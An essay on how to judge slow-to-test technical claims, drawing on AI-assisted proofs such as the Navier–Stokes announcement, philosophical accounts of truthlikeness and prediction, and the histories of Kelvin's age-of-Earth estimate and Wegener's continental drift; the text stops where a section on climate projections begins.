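# Judging speculative technical claims when tests are slow

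## What it means to judge a claim before it can be tested

The *verification lag* of a technical claim is the time between someone making the claim and a test that could settle it. A chemist may be able to test a guess about a reaction in an afternoon. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents and the first computer projections of global warming took decades to test. No test has yet settled string theory or forecasts of artificial intelligence such as the 2025 scenario AI 2027. People who meet a claim before it can be tested have to decide whether to believe it, put work into it or act on it.

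The time it takes to test a claim can vary enormously even within one field. In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that its system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to translate into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Weeks later, mathematicians were still working to understand the proof, though few of them doubted the result. No program can certify a forecast of what AI systems will be doing in 2040, and that year is more than a decade away. In the meantime, critics can check the forecast's arithmetic, dispute its inputs, and watch a *proxy*, something measurable now that stands in for the claim.

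### A proof that a machine could check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had asked whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer in 2000. OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on the question, and the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once on an unreleased model. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates their theorem, in which a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it within a bounded region for a limited time, and the fluid's top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1 while its energy stays finite. The theorem answers only the two of the official problem's four versions that allow an outside force.

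As of December 2026, most mathematicians who have commented think the theorem is true, but very few would claim to understand the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that the Lean code compiled as expected and that his colleagues seemed to agree it was correct. He also said that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands.

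In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the paper's written argument with the Lean code and found that the two diverge. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a certain function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest statement in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, because the code uses a different infinite series to reach its bound. Elsewhere both the bound and the reasoning behind it differ. To show how easily this can happen, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a false proof that factorised the cubic wrongly, and asked for that proof in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. A theorem can therefore have a Lean proof that compiles while the written argument for it remains unchecked.

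They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

The official verdict will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, said the problem had "apparently been settled". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute still wrote of "claims" and defended taking time to evaluate them. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted, according to a Hindustan Times explainer, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster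 posted a paper claiming blowup with no outside force. Outsiders could not fully check it because the pair had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step needs.

OpenAI's announcement therefore combined claims that take very different amounts of time to test. A computer could check the theorem within a day, provided that people also confirmed that the statement typed into Lean was the right one. Three months later, it was still unsettled whether the written argument was sound. It may take years to learn whether the proof contains ideas that other mathematicians can use. A forecast for 2040 is like the written argument, because people can only read it, probe it and judge it.

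### Right about what?

When a forecast misses, its defenders often call it "directionally right". The phrase is of little use unless they say which part was right. A claim can be correct about the sign of an effect (up or down, yes or no), its size, its date, or the mechanism that produces it.

Isaac Newton's account of the shape of the Earth was partly right. In the *Principia* of 1687 he calculated that rotation should flatten the Earth at the poles by about one part in 230. French surveyors' measurements later suggested that the Earth was instead stretched towards the poles. The dispute lasted until an expedition to Lapland in 1736–37 measured a degree of latitude in the far north, and the result supported Newton's prediction. The modern figure for the flattening is about one part in 298. Newton was right that the Earth is flattened and right about the main mechanism, but he overestimated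 the amount by roughly 30 percent because he assumed that the Earth is equally dense throughout, when its core is much denser than its crust.

A forecast can be right about an event but wrong about its date. Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge announced one in November 2026, and specialists in Lean certified it the next day. If the proof stands, Tao's date was more than twenty years too late. The same article mentions a panel of forecasters who gave a 10% chance that another of Clay's prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. That forecast is harder to score, because events with a 10% chance do happen, and a single one cannot show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

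These partial successes are not equally impressive. Someone who guesses at random will get the sign of a change right about half the time, so a correct sign alone is weak evidence for the theory behind it. A correct size or date is much harder to get by luck. A correct mechanism matters most to anyone who wants to extend the claim to new conditions. Newton's successors could replace his assumption of uniform density with a better one and keep the rest of his calculation. Wegener, by contrast, was right that the continents move but wrong about what moves them.

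How precise a claim needs to be also depends on the decision at hand. An engineer setting the height of a sea wall needs to know how much the water will rise and by when. A government deciding whether to measure sea level at all may only need to know whether it will rise or fall.

### Asimov and the shape of the Earth

The best-known defence of the idea that some errors are smaller than others is "The Relativity of Wrong", an essay the science writer Isaac Asimov published in the 1980s. A student of English literature had written to him that people in every century believed they understood the universe and turned out to be wrong. The student inferred that modern knowledge must be wrong too. Asimov replied that "right" and "wrong" are not absolute, and he illustrated this with figures for the Earth's curvature.

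The beliefs that the Earth is flat and that it is a sphere are both false, but the error in the first is about 300 times as large. A flat Earth would not curve at all, while a sphere of the Earth's size would curve by about 8 inches to the mile everywhere, meaning that over the first mile the ground drops 8 inches below a straight sighting line. The Earth is close to an oblate spheroid, a sphere slightly flattened at the poles, so its curvature varies from 7.973 to 8.027 inches to the mile. People who believed in a flat Earth were therefore off by about 8 inches to the mile, and people who believed in a sphere by at most 0.027 of an inch.

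Asimov's figures also explain why the flat Earth was a reasonable belief for so long, and they show that how bad an error is depends on what people use the theory for. A drop of eight inches in a mile is far too little to notice when laying out a field. But the drop grows with the square of the distance, so over a hundred miles it comes to more than a mile, and a navigator who ignores it will soon be in trouble.

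The argument is convincing for the case Asimov chose, but that case is an easy one. All three theories give a value for curvature, so they can be ranked on a single scale, and Asimov already knew the true value. Someone in 1680 could not have worked out how wrong the spherical theory was from the theory alone. Before a decisive test, nobody can measure how far a theory is from the truth. Asimov gives a good reason not to reject a theory merely because it contains errors, but he doesn't give a method for telling in advance whether a theory is off by 0.027 of an inch or by 8 inches.

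### Truthlikeness

Philosophers have tried to define closeness to the truth for theories in general, including those that differ on many points at once. Their word for it is *truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude. Karl Popper, who held that science can never establish its theories as true, wanted to be able to say that it still makes progress when one false theory replaces another. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he proposed a definition. Take everything that follows logically from a theory and sort it into true consequences and false ones. Theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if

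- every true consequence of A also follows from B,
- every false consequence of B also follows from A, and
- B has at least one true consequence that A lacks, or A has at least one false consequence that B lacks.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition, though it looks like common sense, can never rank one false theory above another. Suppose that B is false and that the definition ranks it above A. Since B is false, it has some false consequence *f*.

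Suppose a true statement *t* follows from B but not from A. The false statement *f* also follows from B, so "*t* and *f*" does too, and it is false because *f* is false. By the definition, every false consequence of B follows from A, so "*t* and *f*" follows from A. But then *t* also follows from A, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose instead that a false statement *g* follows from A but not from B. The statement "either *f* is false or *g* is true" is true because *f* is false, and it follows from A because *g* does. By the definition, every true consequence of A follows from B, so B implies this statement too. But B also implies *f*, so B must imply *g*, which again contradicts what we supposed.

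A false theory cannot gain a truth without also gaining a falsehood, or lose a falsehood without also losing a truth. Popper's definition therefore cannot rank the theory that the Earth is a sphere as closer to the truth than the theory that it is flat, and any account of truthlikeness ought to get that comparison right.

Most later accounts, including those of Tichý, Risto Hilpinen, Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie, measure a theory's similarity to the truth instead of counting its consequences. In a standard toy example, the truth is that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy gets one of the three features wrong, so its distance from the truth is 1/3. The theory that it is cold, dry and still gets all three wrong, so its distance is 1. For a theory that leaves some features open, Tichý and Oddie average the distance over all the possibilities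 it allows. A person who says nothing about the weather allows all eight combinations and scores 1/2. The false but detailed theory, at 1/3, is therefore nearer the truth than saying nothing, which makes precise the idea that a definite forecast can be worth having even when it is wrong.

Miller objected that the ranking depends on the language used to describe the world, a problem that applies to similarity measures in general. For example, weather could be called "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the two vocabularies can express exactly the same facts.

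| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Theory B | no | no | no | yes | yes |

If we describe the weather using the terms hot, rainy and windy, A has one error and B has three. These counts reverse if we use the terms hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan instead.

The obvious reply, that "rainy" is a natural property and "Minnesotan" is a contrivance, works for the weather because people know which properties are causally relevant. It works less well in a new field, where people may disagree about which quantities are natural. Miller's problem can also arise with ordinary quantities. Suppose that a technology is twelve doublings of performance short of some threshold, and that performance doubles twice a year, so that it crosses the threshold in six years. Ada thinks the gap is eight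 doublings and the pace is two a year, so she expects four years. Ben also thinks the gap is eight, but he thinks the pace is four doublings every three years, so he expects six. Ada makes fewer errors than Ben if we score gap and pace (one against two), but more if we score gap and date (two against one). Neither scoring is contrived. A planner who needed the date would have done better with Ben, whose mistakes cancelled out, and a researcher who wanted to predict the next doubling would have done better with Ada.

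So there is no neutral number for how wrong a theory is. People can still compare theories on quantities they have named in advance and have a reason to care about, which is much better than deciding afterwards which errors were unimportant.

### Believing a theory and working on it

Besides judging how well a theory describes the world, scientists have to decide what to work on. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that this decision needs a different standard. In his terms, scientists *accept* a theory when they treat it as if it were true, and *pursue* it when they judge it worth further work. He thought they should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved far fewer overall.

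His reason was that, historically, a new theory nearly always starts out weaker than its established rivals. Galileo's physics at first explained far less than Aristotle's, which had been developed for centuries, and John Dalton's atomic theory of the early nineteenth century could not explain many chemical results. If scientists worked only on theories they already had grounds to accept, no new theory would ever get the attention it needs to catch up.

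The distinction is widely useful, but Laudan's test for pursuit relies on a rate of progress, which is easy to misjudge over a short stretch. A theory with one early success can seem to be progressing very fast. The test also ignores how much money and effort pursuit takes. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher, had argued long before that an unlikely hypothesis deserves early attention if testing it takes little of either. This consideration counts against many slow claims, because their decisive tests are expensive or far off and pursuing them can take whole careers.

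Acting on a claim does not require accepting it. A family insures its house without believing that the house will burn down, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. Someone can likewise prepare for a forecast she thinks is probably wrong, but she needs some idea of how probable it is and what the preparation would require. People tend to go wrong when they substitute one judgment about a claim for another, for instance when researchers with good reasons to keep working on a theory begin to speak as though those reasons were evidence that it is true.

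### Prediction and accommodation

Until a theory can be decisively tested, most of the evidence for it consists of facts people already know. Fitting a theory to those facts is called *accommodation*. An *advance prediction* is a consequence of the theory stated before the outcome is known. For example, Newton predicted that the Earth is flattened at the poles about fifty years before measurements confirmed it. Many scientists give successful advance predictions extra weight, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether they should.

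The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces the argument to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant, and he found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them much weight. John Maynard Keynes later gave the clearest version of Mill's side. He argued that a hypothesis is supported by the data it fits and any prior grounds for proposing it, and that the order in which these arrived adds no support. In his view, people who make predictions usually have good prior grounds, and observers wrongly credit the prediction with the support those grounds provide.

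The main argument on the other side comes from a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, which show no pattern, then writes down all 99 results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both now hold the same theory, *T*, and the same evidence, *E*, supports it. Yet almost anyone would bet on the hundredth toss with the person who predicted. If *O* means that the evidence went into the making of the theory, Maher's claim is that

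P(*T* | *E* and not *O*) > P(*T* | *E* and *O*).

He explains that the run of successes is evidence about the predictor's method. The chance of guessing all 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 600 billion billion billion. Unless a reliable method of prediction was even less likely than that to begin with, the predictor probably has one. The person who copied down the results has given no sign of having a method.

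In Maher's argument, prediction is valuable as a sign of a reliable method, which does not really contradict Keynes. Peter Lipton proposed that it is also a sign that a theory has not been fudged. A theorist who already knows the answer can add awkward assumptions until her theory fits, and may not notice she is doing it, but she cannot do this if she has not seen the answer. For example, when some substances turned out to gain weight on burning, defenders of phlogiston, a substance that things supposedly lose as they burn, suggested that it had negative weight. Outsiders would not need to know when the data came in if they could inspect every assumption and judge its quality perfectly. They usually cannot, and it is even harder with a large model full of adjustable numbers.

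Colin Howson used a simple example to show that evidence can support a theory built to fit it, which some philosophers had denied. Suppose someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each back, and finds that some fraction of them are black. The data strongly support the hypothesis that the urn holds about that fraction of black tickets, even though the hypothesis was derived from them. The example works because everyone accepts the background assumptions that the tickets do not change and that every draw has the same chance of coming up black.

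John Worrall's account covers both kinds of case and applies most directly to forecasting models. Many theories have a core idea and some free parameters, which are numbers that the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light, so a physicist calculates it from the lamp's bright and dark fringes. Those fringes support the calculated value only if we assume that light is a wave, and they don't support the wave theory itself. Support for the core has to come from results that follow from it without such fitting, or from using the fitted value to correctly predict the result of a different experiment.

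Worrall argues that the date of a discovery does not matter in itself. A theory can gain support from a fact that was already known, much as it would from a prediction, as long as nobody needed that fact to construct the theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein derived it from general relativity, but he had not used it to build the theory, so on this view it counts in the theory's favour. Claims that take a long time to test can therefore gain support from old facts.

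A forecaster who fits a growth curve to past data and extends it for twenty years assumes that growth will keep the same shape. If growth has that shape, the data determine its rate, but they are much weaker evidence that the shape will last. Even a close fit to the past is weak evidence of this if the forecaster chose the curve because it fitted.

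## Kelvin's age of the Earth and Wegener's moving continents

In 1862 the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth's surface had solidified about 98 million years ago. The modern figure for the age of the Earth is about 4.5 billion years. Fifty years later, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. He was wrong about the forces that moved them and overestimated Greenland's speed by a factor of about a thousand, but the continents do move. Both cases depended heavily on whether rock that is rigid in every short test can flow over millions of years.

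### A date from underground heat

Rock gets warmer with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, Thomson assumed that the whole Earth had once been solid and at the melting temperature of rock, that its surface had then cooled quickly and stayed cool, and that heat escaped from the interior only by conduction. At first only a thin layer would cool, and the temperature would rise steeply with depth. As the cooled layer thickened, the rise would become more gradual, so Thomson could estimate from its present steepness how long the cooling had lasted.

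The cooled layer is thin enough that the Earth's curvature hardly matters. Joseph Fourier's theory of heat then gives the temperature gradient near the surface as

G = T / √(πκt),

where T is the initial temperature above that of the surface, t is the time since cooling began, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly temperature changes spread through rock. Rearranged, this gives the age:

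t = T² / (πκG²).

Kelvin took T as 7,000 °F (about 3,900 °C), κ as 400 square feet a year (1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s) and G as 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth (0.036 °C per metre). T divided by G is 350,000 feet, so

t = 350,000² / (π × 400) ≈ 98 million years.

The inputs were rough, and the formula squares both T and G. A melting temperature of 10,000 °F would give 200 million years. Measured gradients ranged from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree per foot, and nobody knew how well rock conducts heat near its melting point. Kelvin therefore set wide limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

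Kelvin also gave reasons for his assumptions. Experiments suggested that molten rock shrinks by about 20 percent when it freezes, so a crust forming on a molten Earth would break up and sink until the planet had solidified from the center outward. He had argued separately that the Earth as a whole is stiffer than glass. He considered whether chemical reactions might be supplying the heat, and judged this extremely improbable though not impossible.

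Kelvin's separate estimate of the Sun's age seemed to confirm the result. Gravity was the only energy source he knew of that could power the Sun for long, and he thought the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. Other scientists arrived at even lower figures, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. *The Triumph of Limited Time* (Burchfield, 1975) describes how the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait and the astronomer Simon Newcomb both estimated about 10 million years. Tait relied on the cooling of the Earth, but thought the Sun could have shone for 100 million years. Newcomb relied on the Sun, but thought the Earth's crust might have solidified 1,000 million years ago. Each allowed far more time on the argument that the other considered decisive, yet for two decades people cited their matching numbers as proof that the methods worked.

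### Better data and a worse answer

In *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* (1897), Kelvin narrowed his range to between 20 and 40 million years, and probably much nearer 20, mainly because of a better measurement of rock's melting point. In 1862 he had chosen a high melting temperature so as not to underestimate the Earth's age. Carl Barus, working in an American laboratory, had since found that diabase, a common dark rock, is thoroughly liquid at about 1,200 °C, less than a third of Kelvin's figure. Because the calculated age is proportional to the square of the temperature, this correction alone would cut 100 million years to just under 10 million. But pressure raises the melting point at depth, and after allowing for that, the geologist Clarence King arrived at 24 million. Kelvin's own more elaborate calculation gave nearly the same result.

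The original estimate of 98 million years was too low by a factor of about 46, and the revised estimate of 24 million by a factor of nearly 190. Barus's measurements were sound, but they made the estimate worse because the excessive temperature they corrected had partly offset an error in the model. No measurement of melting points could fix that error. Kelvin's range covered uncertainty about the numbers he put into his formula, but hardly any about whether the formula described the Earth.

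### Perry's objection

In 1894 Lord Salisbury, a former prime minister, used Kelvin's limit on the age of the Earth to attack the theory of natural selection. The attack provoked John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, to check the calculation. He thought it hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's mathematics, so he examined the assumptions instead.

Perry saw that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would rise greatly if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. The interior would then keep supplying heat to the outer rock, so the temperature gradient near the surface would stay steep for much longer. In one of his examples, an interior that conducted heat ten times as well as the crust multiplied Kelvin's estimate by 56, to about 5.5 billion years.

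Convection, in which hot material rises and cool material sinks, would have a similar effect. If a solid lid of thickness L covers an interior so well stirred that its temperature is uniform, the heat leaking out through the lid comes from the whole planet instead of from a thin outer layer. The interior then takes roughly RL/(3κ) to lose two-thirds of its heat, where R is the Earth's radius. For a lid 50 km thick and Kelvin's value of κ, this is about 2.9 billion years. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, by the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter (American Scientist, 2007), reports a similar result. With modern values for the properties of rock, Perry's model fits the measured gradients for ages of up to 2 or 3 billion years.

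Perry published his argument in *Nature* in January 1895, together with some of his correspondence with Tait. Tait had asked how anyone could choose between Perry's conditions and Kelvin's when there were no data to test either. Perry replied that Kelvin's case was lost as soon as someone showed that other conditions were possible. That is a good reply to someone who claims to have found the greatest possible age of the Earth, but a weaker one to someone who claims only to have found the most probable age, because a bare possibility may be very unlikely. Perry therefore also gave reasons to think that the interior was at least partly fluid.

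Kelvin answered the part of the argument he could test. Perry had suggested that rock might conduct heat better as it gets hotter. In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), Kelvin reported experiments by Robert Weber in which the conductivity of basalt and marble barely changed with temperature, while that of rock salt, anhydrite and quartz fell. He also objected to Perry's mathematics, and Perry's correction reduced the figure in one of his examples by about 70 percent. Many readers could reasonably have concluded that Perry had lost. *On the Age of the World*, a geological paper published the same year, called it "almost certain" that his hypothesis about conductivity had no support. But Weber's experiments could not show whether the Earth's interior circulates.

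Kelvin conceded to Perry that underground heat alone might allow an age of 4,000 million years, but he still insisted on a much lower limit because of the Sun.

Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the Earth barely yields to the tides, which shows that its outer 1,500 km or so are as rigid as steel. Perry pointed out that the tides test rock for only a few hours, whereas the Earth has had perhaps a billion years to change shape. Kelvin knew that some materials are rigid over short periods but flow over long ones. England and colleagues describe one of his favourite demonstrations, in which he put corks beneath a layer of shoemaker's wax and bullets on top. The wax seemed solid, but within a year the bullets had sunk through it and the corks had risen. Kelvin used this to illustrate the ether, the medium he thought carried light, but never applied it to the Earth.

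### The mistaken story about radioactivity

England and colleagues find that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model barely changes the age it gives for the Earth, though the usual account is that he went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radioactive decay releases heat, and Ernest Rutherford soon argued that this overturned Kelvin's limit. The heat from decay inside the Earth is equal to about half of all the heat now leaving it. But this heat arises throughout the mantle, the 2,900 km of rock between the crust and the core. In Kelvin's model, conduction can draw heat from only the outermost 100 km in 100 million years, a layer equal to about 5 percent of the mantle's volume.

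Radioactivity mattered much more for dating rocks. By 1907 the American chemist Bertram Boltwood was using the decay of uranium into lead to date minerals, and he estimated that the oldest was more than 2 billion years old. In 1956 Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to put the Earth's age at 4.55 billion years. Counted from 1862, the full verification lag was thus 94 years, though there was strong evidence against Kelvin after 45. His limit on the Sun's age failed because of the fusion of hydrogen into helium, an energy source nobody could have identified in 1862, but his limit on the Earth's age failed because of convection, which physicists already understood.

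The geologist Thomas Chamberlin came close to identifying what was wrong with Kelvin's estimate at the time. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), he warned that precise and elegant mathematics can distract people from weak premises. He questioned whether the Earth had ever been molten, since a planet that grew slowly from falling meteorites might have stayed solid. He also complained that Kelvin had not considered the alternatives.

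People should not simply have believed the geologists. William Sollas of Oxford used the thickness of sedimentary rocks to estimate that the Cambrian period had begun less than 17 million years ago. The modern figure is about 540 million. According to Burchfield, the American geologist W J McGee arrived at a mean of 6 billion years for the age of the Earth, which looks impressive, but his limits were 10 million and 5 trillion years. Many earlier geologists had refused to set any limit at all. Kelvin was right that the Earth has a finite age and that physics could help to find it, and the argument with him pushed geologists to make their own estimates.

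In 1862 a careful reader could have believed that if the Earth is solid, cools only by conduction and has no internal source of heat, then it is probably between 20 and 400 million years old. That conditional statement is still true. By 1897 Kelvin was treating its assumptions as established, although Perry had already shown how much the estimate depended on them.

### Wegener's evidence

In 1912, Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He expanded the theory in a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, which went through four editions between 1915 and 1929. In *The Continental Drift Controversy*, a history of the debate, Frankel counts six major arguments in the 1912 version alone.

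Some of the evidence for moving continents predated Wegener. The coasts of South America and Africa look as if they would fit together. O'Hara (2018) recounts in *Continental Drift* that by the 1870s geologists had concluded that Africa, India and Australia were once connected, because similar fossil plants and reptiles turned up on all three. They commonly assumed that the land between them had sunk to become ocean floor. Wegener objected that a continent could not sink, because continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material below, much as ice floats on water. He concluded that the continents must have moved sideways.

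He also matched rock formations across the Atlantic. A belt of folded mountains at the southern tip of Africa, for example, seemed to continue near Buenos Aires. Wegener compared this to fitting together the pieces of a torn newspaper and then checking whether the lines of print run across the tear. The rocks were better evidence than the coastlines, whose fit had helped to suggest the theory, because once the continents were in place Wegener could not move the mountain belts to make them match.

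Traces of past climates supported the same reconstruction. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets left scratched rock and glacial debris in South America, southern Africa, Australia and India. If the continents had always been where they are now, ice must have covered land close to the equator, but if they had been joined near the South Pole, a much more compact ice sheet could account for the traces. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* notes that Wegener also pointed to coal and fossil corals in Europe and North America, where the climate is now too cold for corals.

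Each of these facts had other possible explanations, and Wegener sometimes overstated how well the evidence matched. Still, his opponents needed a sunken land bridge to explain the fossils and an unexplained change of climate for the ice, while he could explain both with one set of continental movements.

### The forces and the speed

Wegener's explanation of what drove the continents was much weaker. He suggested a slight push away from the poles, caused by the Earth's rotation, and a westward drag from the tides. Both forces exist, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in *The Earth* (1924) that they were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor or fold rock into mountains.

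A rough calculation shows that the push away from the poles would produce stresses far below the strength of rock. The push is roughly a millionth of a continent's weight. A slab of crust 35 km thick exerts a pressure of nearly 10,000 atmospheres on its base, so the sideways stress there would be about a hundredth of an atmosphere. Even if the push built up across a continent 5,000 km wide and all of it acted on the leading edge, the stress at that edge would be only about 1.4 atmospheres. Rock typically withstands hundreds or thousands. Tidal drag does not solve the problem either, because critics calculated that a tidal force strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth's rotation within about a year.

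Wegener answered that a small force can move an object through a very stiff fluid if it acts for long enough. Jeffreys replied that rock has a finite strength, below which it does not flow. Wegener's theory also contradicted itself, because the ocean floor had to be soft enough for the Americas to plough through it, yet hard enough to crumple their western edges into mountains. Wegener admitted in his last edition that the theory's Newton had not yet appeared.

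Wegener did have a direct test in mind. He thought Greenland had separated from Norway only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, so it should still be moving away from Europe at tens of metres a year. He compared the longitudes that expeditions had measured in north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907, and Greenland seemed to have moved west by about 9 metres a year in the first interval and 32 in the second. But the old longitudes depended on observations of the Moon and could be wrong by hundreds of metres. In the 1920s, measurements that used radio time signals seemed to confirm a rate of about 36 metres a year, but Danish surveyors found no such movement in the following decade. The true rate is about 2 centimetres a year, which was far too slow to detect at the time, so the apparent success of Wegener's prediction was due to measurement error.

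### Stripes on the ocean floor

The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms from molten rock at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards on both sides and eventually sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. On this view the continents travel with the ocean floor rather than ploughing through it.

Surveys had already found stripes on the floor of the Pacific where the Earth's magnetic field is alternately a little stronger and a little weaker than average. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained them by combining Hess's idea with evidence that the Earth's field reverses direction from time to time. Lawrence Morley, in Canada, had the same idea independently. Molten rock records the direction of the field as it cools. If the floor spreads from a ridge, each reversal should leave matching stripes on either side,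 and the widths of the stripes should correspond to the times between reversals, which geologists had dated from lava on land.

Part of this was accommodation, since the stripes were already known. The symmetry and the match with the dates were predictions, and surveys confirmed both in 1966. The stripes can also be used to calculate how fast the sea floor spreads. On the ridge south-west of Iceland, the boundary left by the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, lies about 8 km from the centre. The floor on each side has therefore moved about 1 centimetre a year, so the two sides separate at about 2 centimetres a year. Within a few years most earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates.

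| | Wegener | Modern view |
|---|---|---|
| Have the continents moved apart? | Yes | Yes |
| What moves? | Continents, through the ocean floor | Plates that carry continents and ocean floor together |
| Speed of Greenland away from Europe | Tens of metres a year | About 2 centimetres a year |
| When Greenland left Norway | 50,000–100,000 years ago | About 55 million years ago |
| Driving force | The Earth's rotation and the tides | Mainly the sinking of cold plates into a slowly convecting mantle |

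### Was the rejection reasonable?

The textbook explanation is that geologists rejected drift because it had no believable mechanism. If so, they seem to have applied the wrong standard, because they accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s while still disagreeing about what drives the plates. Scientists often accept that something happens before they know why. Geologists accepted the ice ages, for instance, long before they agreed on a cause.

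The historian Naomi Oreskes doubts that the missing mechanism was the real reason geologists rejected drift. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), she asks why American geologists were so hostile when their European colleagues were more receptive. The physics was the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Her answer, according to a review of the book in Times Higher Education, *The shifting fortunes of drift*, is that drift conflicted with the Americans' methods and deepest beliefs. Many of them also held a version of the floating-crust theory called the Pratt model, which was hard to reconcile with drift. They were not content with their existing theories either. *Plate tectonics* (Oreskes, 2011) quotes the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complaining in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". The older theory, that mountains were wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking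 Earth, had lost ground after the discovery of radioactive heat.

On a more charitable reading, geologists were right to withhold acceptance until better evidence arrived. Pellegrini (2019) cites writers who explain the long controversy partly by the difficulty of testing drift with the techniques then available. There is a good case for this reading, because the mechanism Wegener proposed failed by a huge margin and his figure for the speed of drift was based on bad measurements. It was sensible in 1926 to give drift a modest probability and wait for better evidence.

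Many American geologists went much further. Some called the theory unscientific, and in 1944 Bailey Willis called it a fairytale. Historians often say that American opinion turned against Wegener at a 1926 symposium in New York, and many think the papers given there justified rejecting every version of drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes both claims. Jeffreys's calculation was a good reason to reject the two forces Wegener had proposed, but it could not rule out forces that nobody had thought of, and it did not explain the matching rocks and the glacial deposits. Those who took it to rule out drift altogether repeated Kelvin's mistake of treating a result about one model as a result about the Earth.

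England and colleagues suggest that geologists might have accepted drift decades earlier if they had paid attention to Perry, because a convecting mantle makes it much easier to believe that continents can move. This may be too optimistic, since the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed in the late 1920s that convection in the mantle could carry the continents, and he persuaded few people who were not already sympathetic. His idea removed one objection to drift but added no new evidence that the continents had moved.

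The charitable reading best fits the people who kept working on drift without insisting that it was true. Alexander du Toit, in South Africa, kept comparing rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, and Beno Gutenberg, who had come from Germany, was teaching students at the California Institute of Technology about drift in the mid-1940s. *Direct and Indirect Evidence* contrasts Gutenberg with most American earth scientists, who thought the matter was closed. Holmes ended his 1944 textbook with a chapter on drift and convection, and warned readers that ideas invented to fit the facts had no scientific value until independent evidence supported them.

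## Climate projections checked decades later

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong mainly because of his model, not the numbers he put into it. Researchers have measured these two kinds of error separately in early projections of global warming.

Carbon dioxide and some other gases let sunlight in but slow the escape of heat to space, so adding them warms the Earth until it again loses as much energy as it receives. Climate scientists have published projections of this warming since about 1970. Each combines a physical model of how strongly the Earth responds with a guess about how much of these gases people will emit. Even a perfect model will give the wrong temperature if its author overestimates how much coal people will burn.

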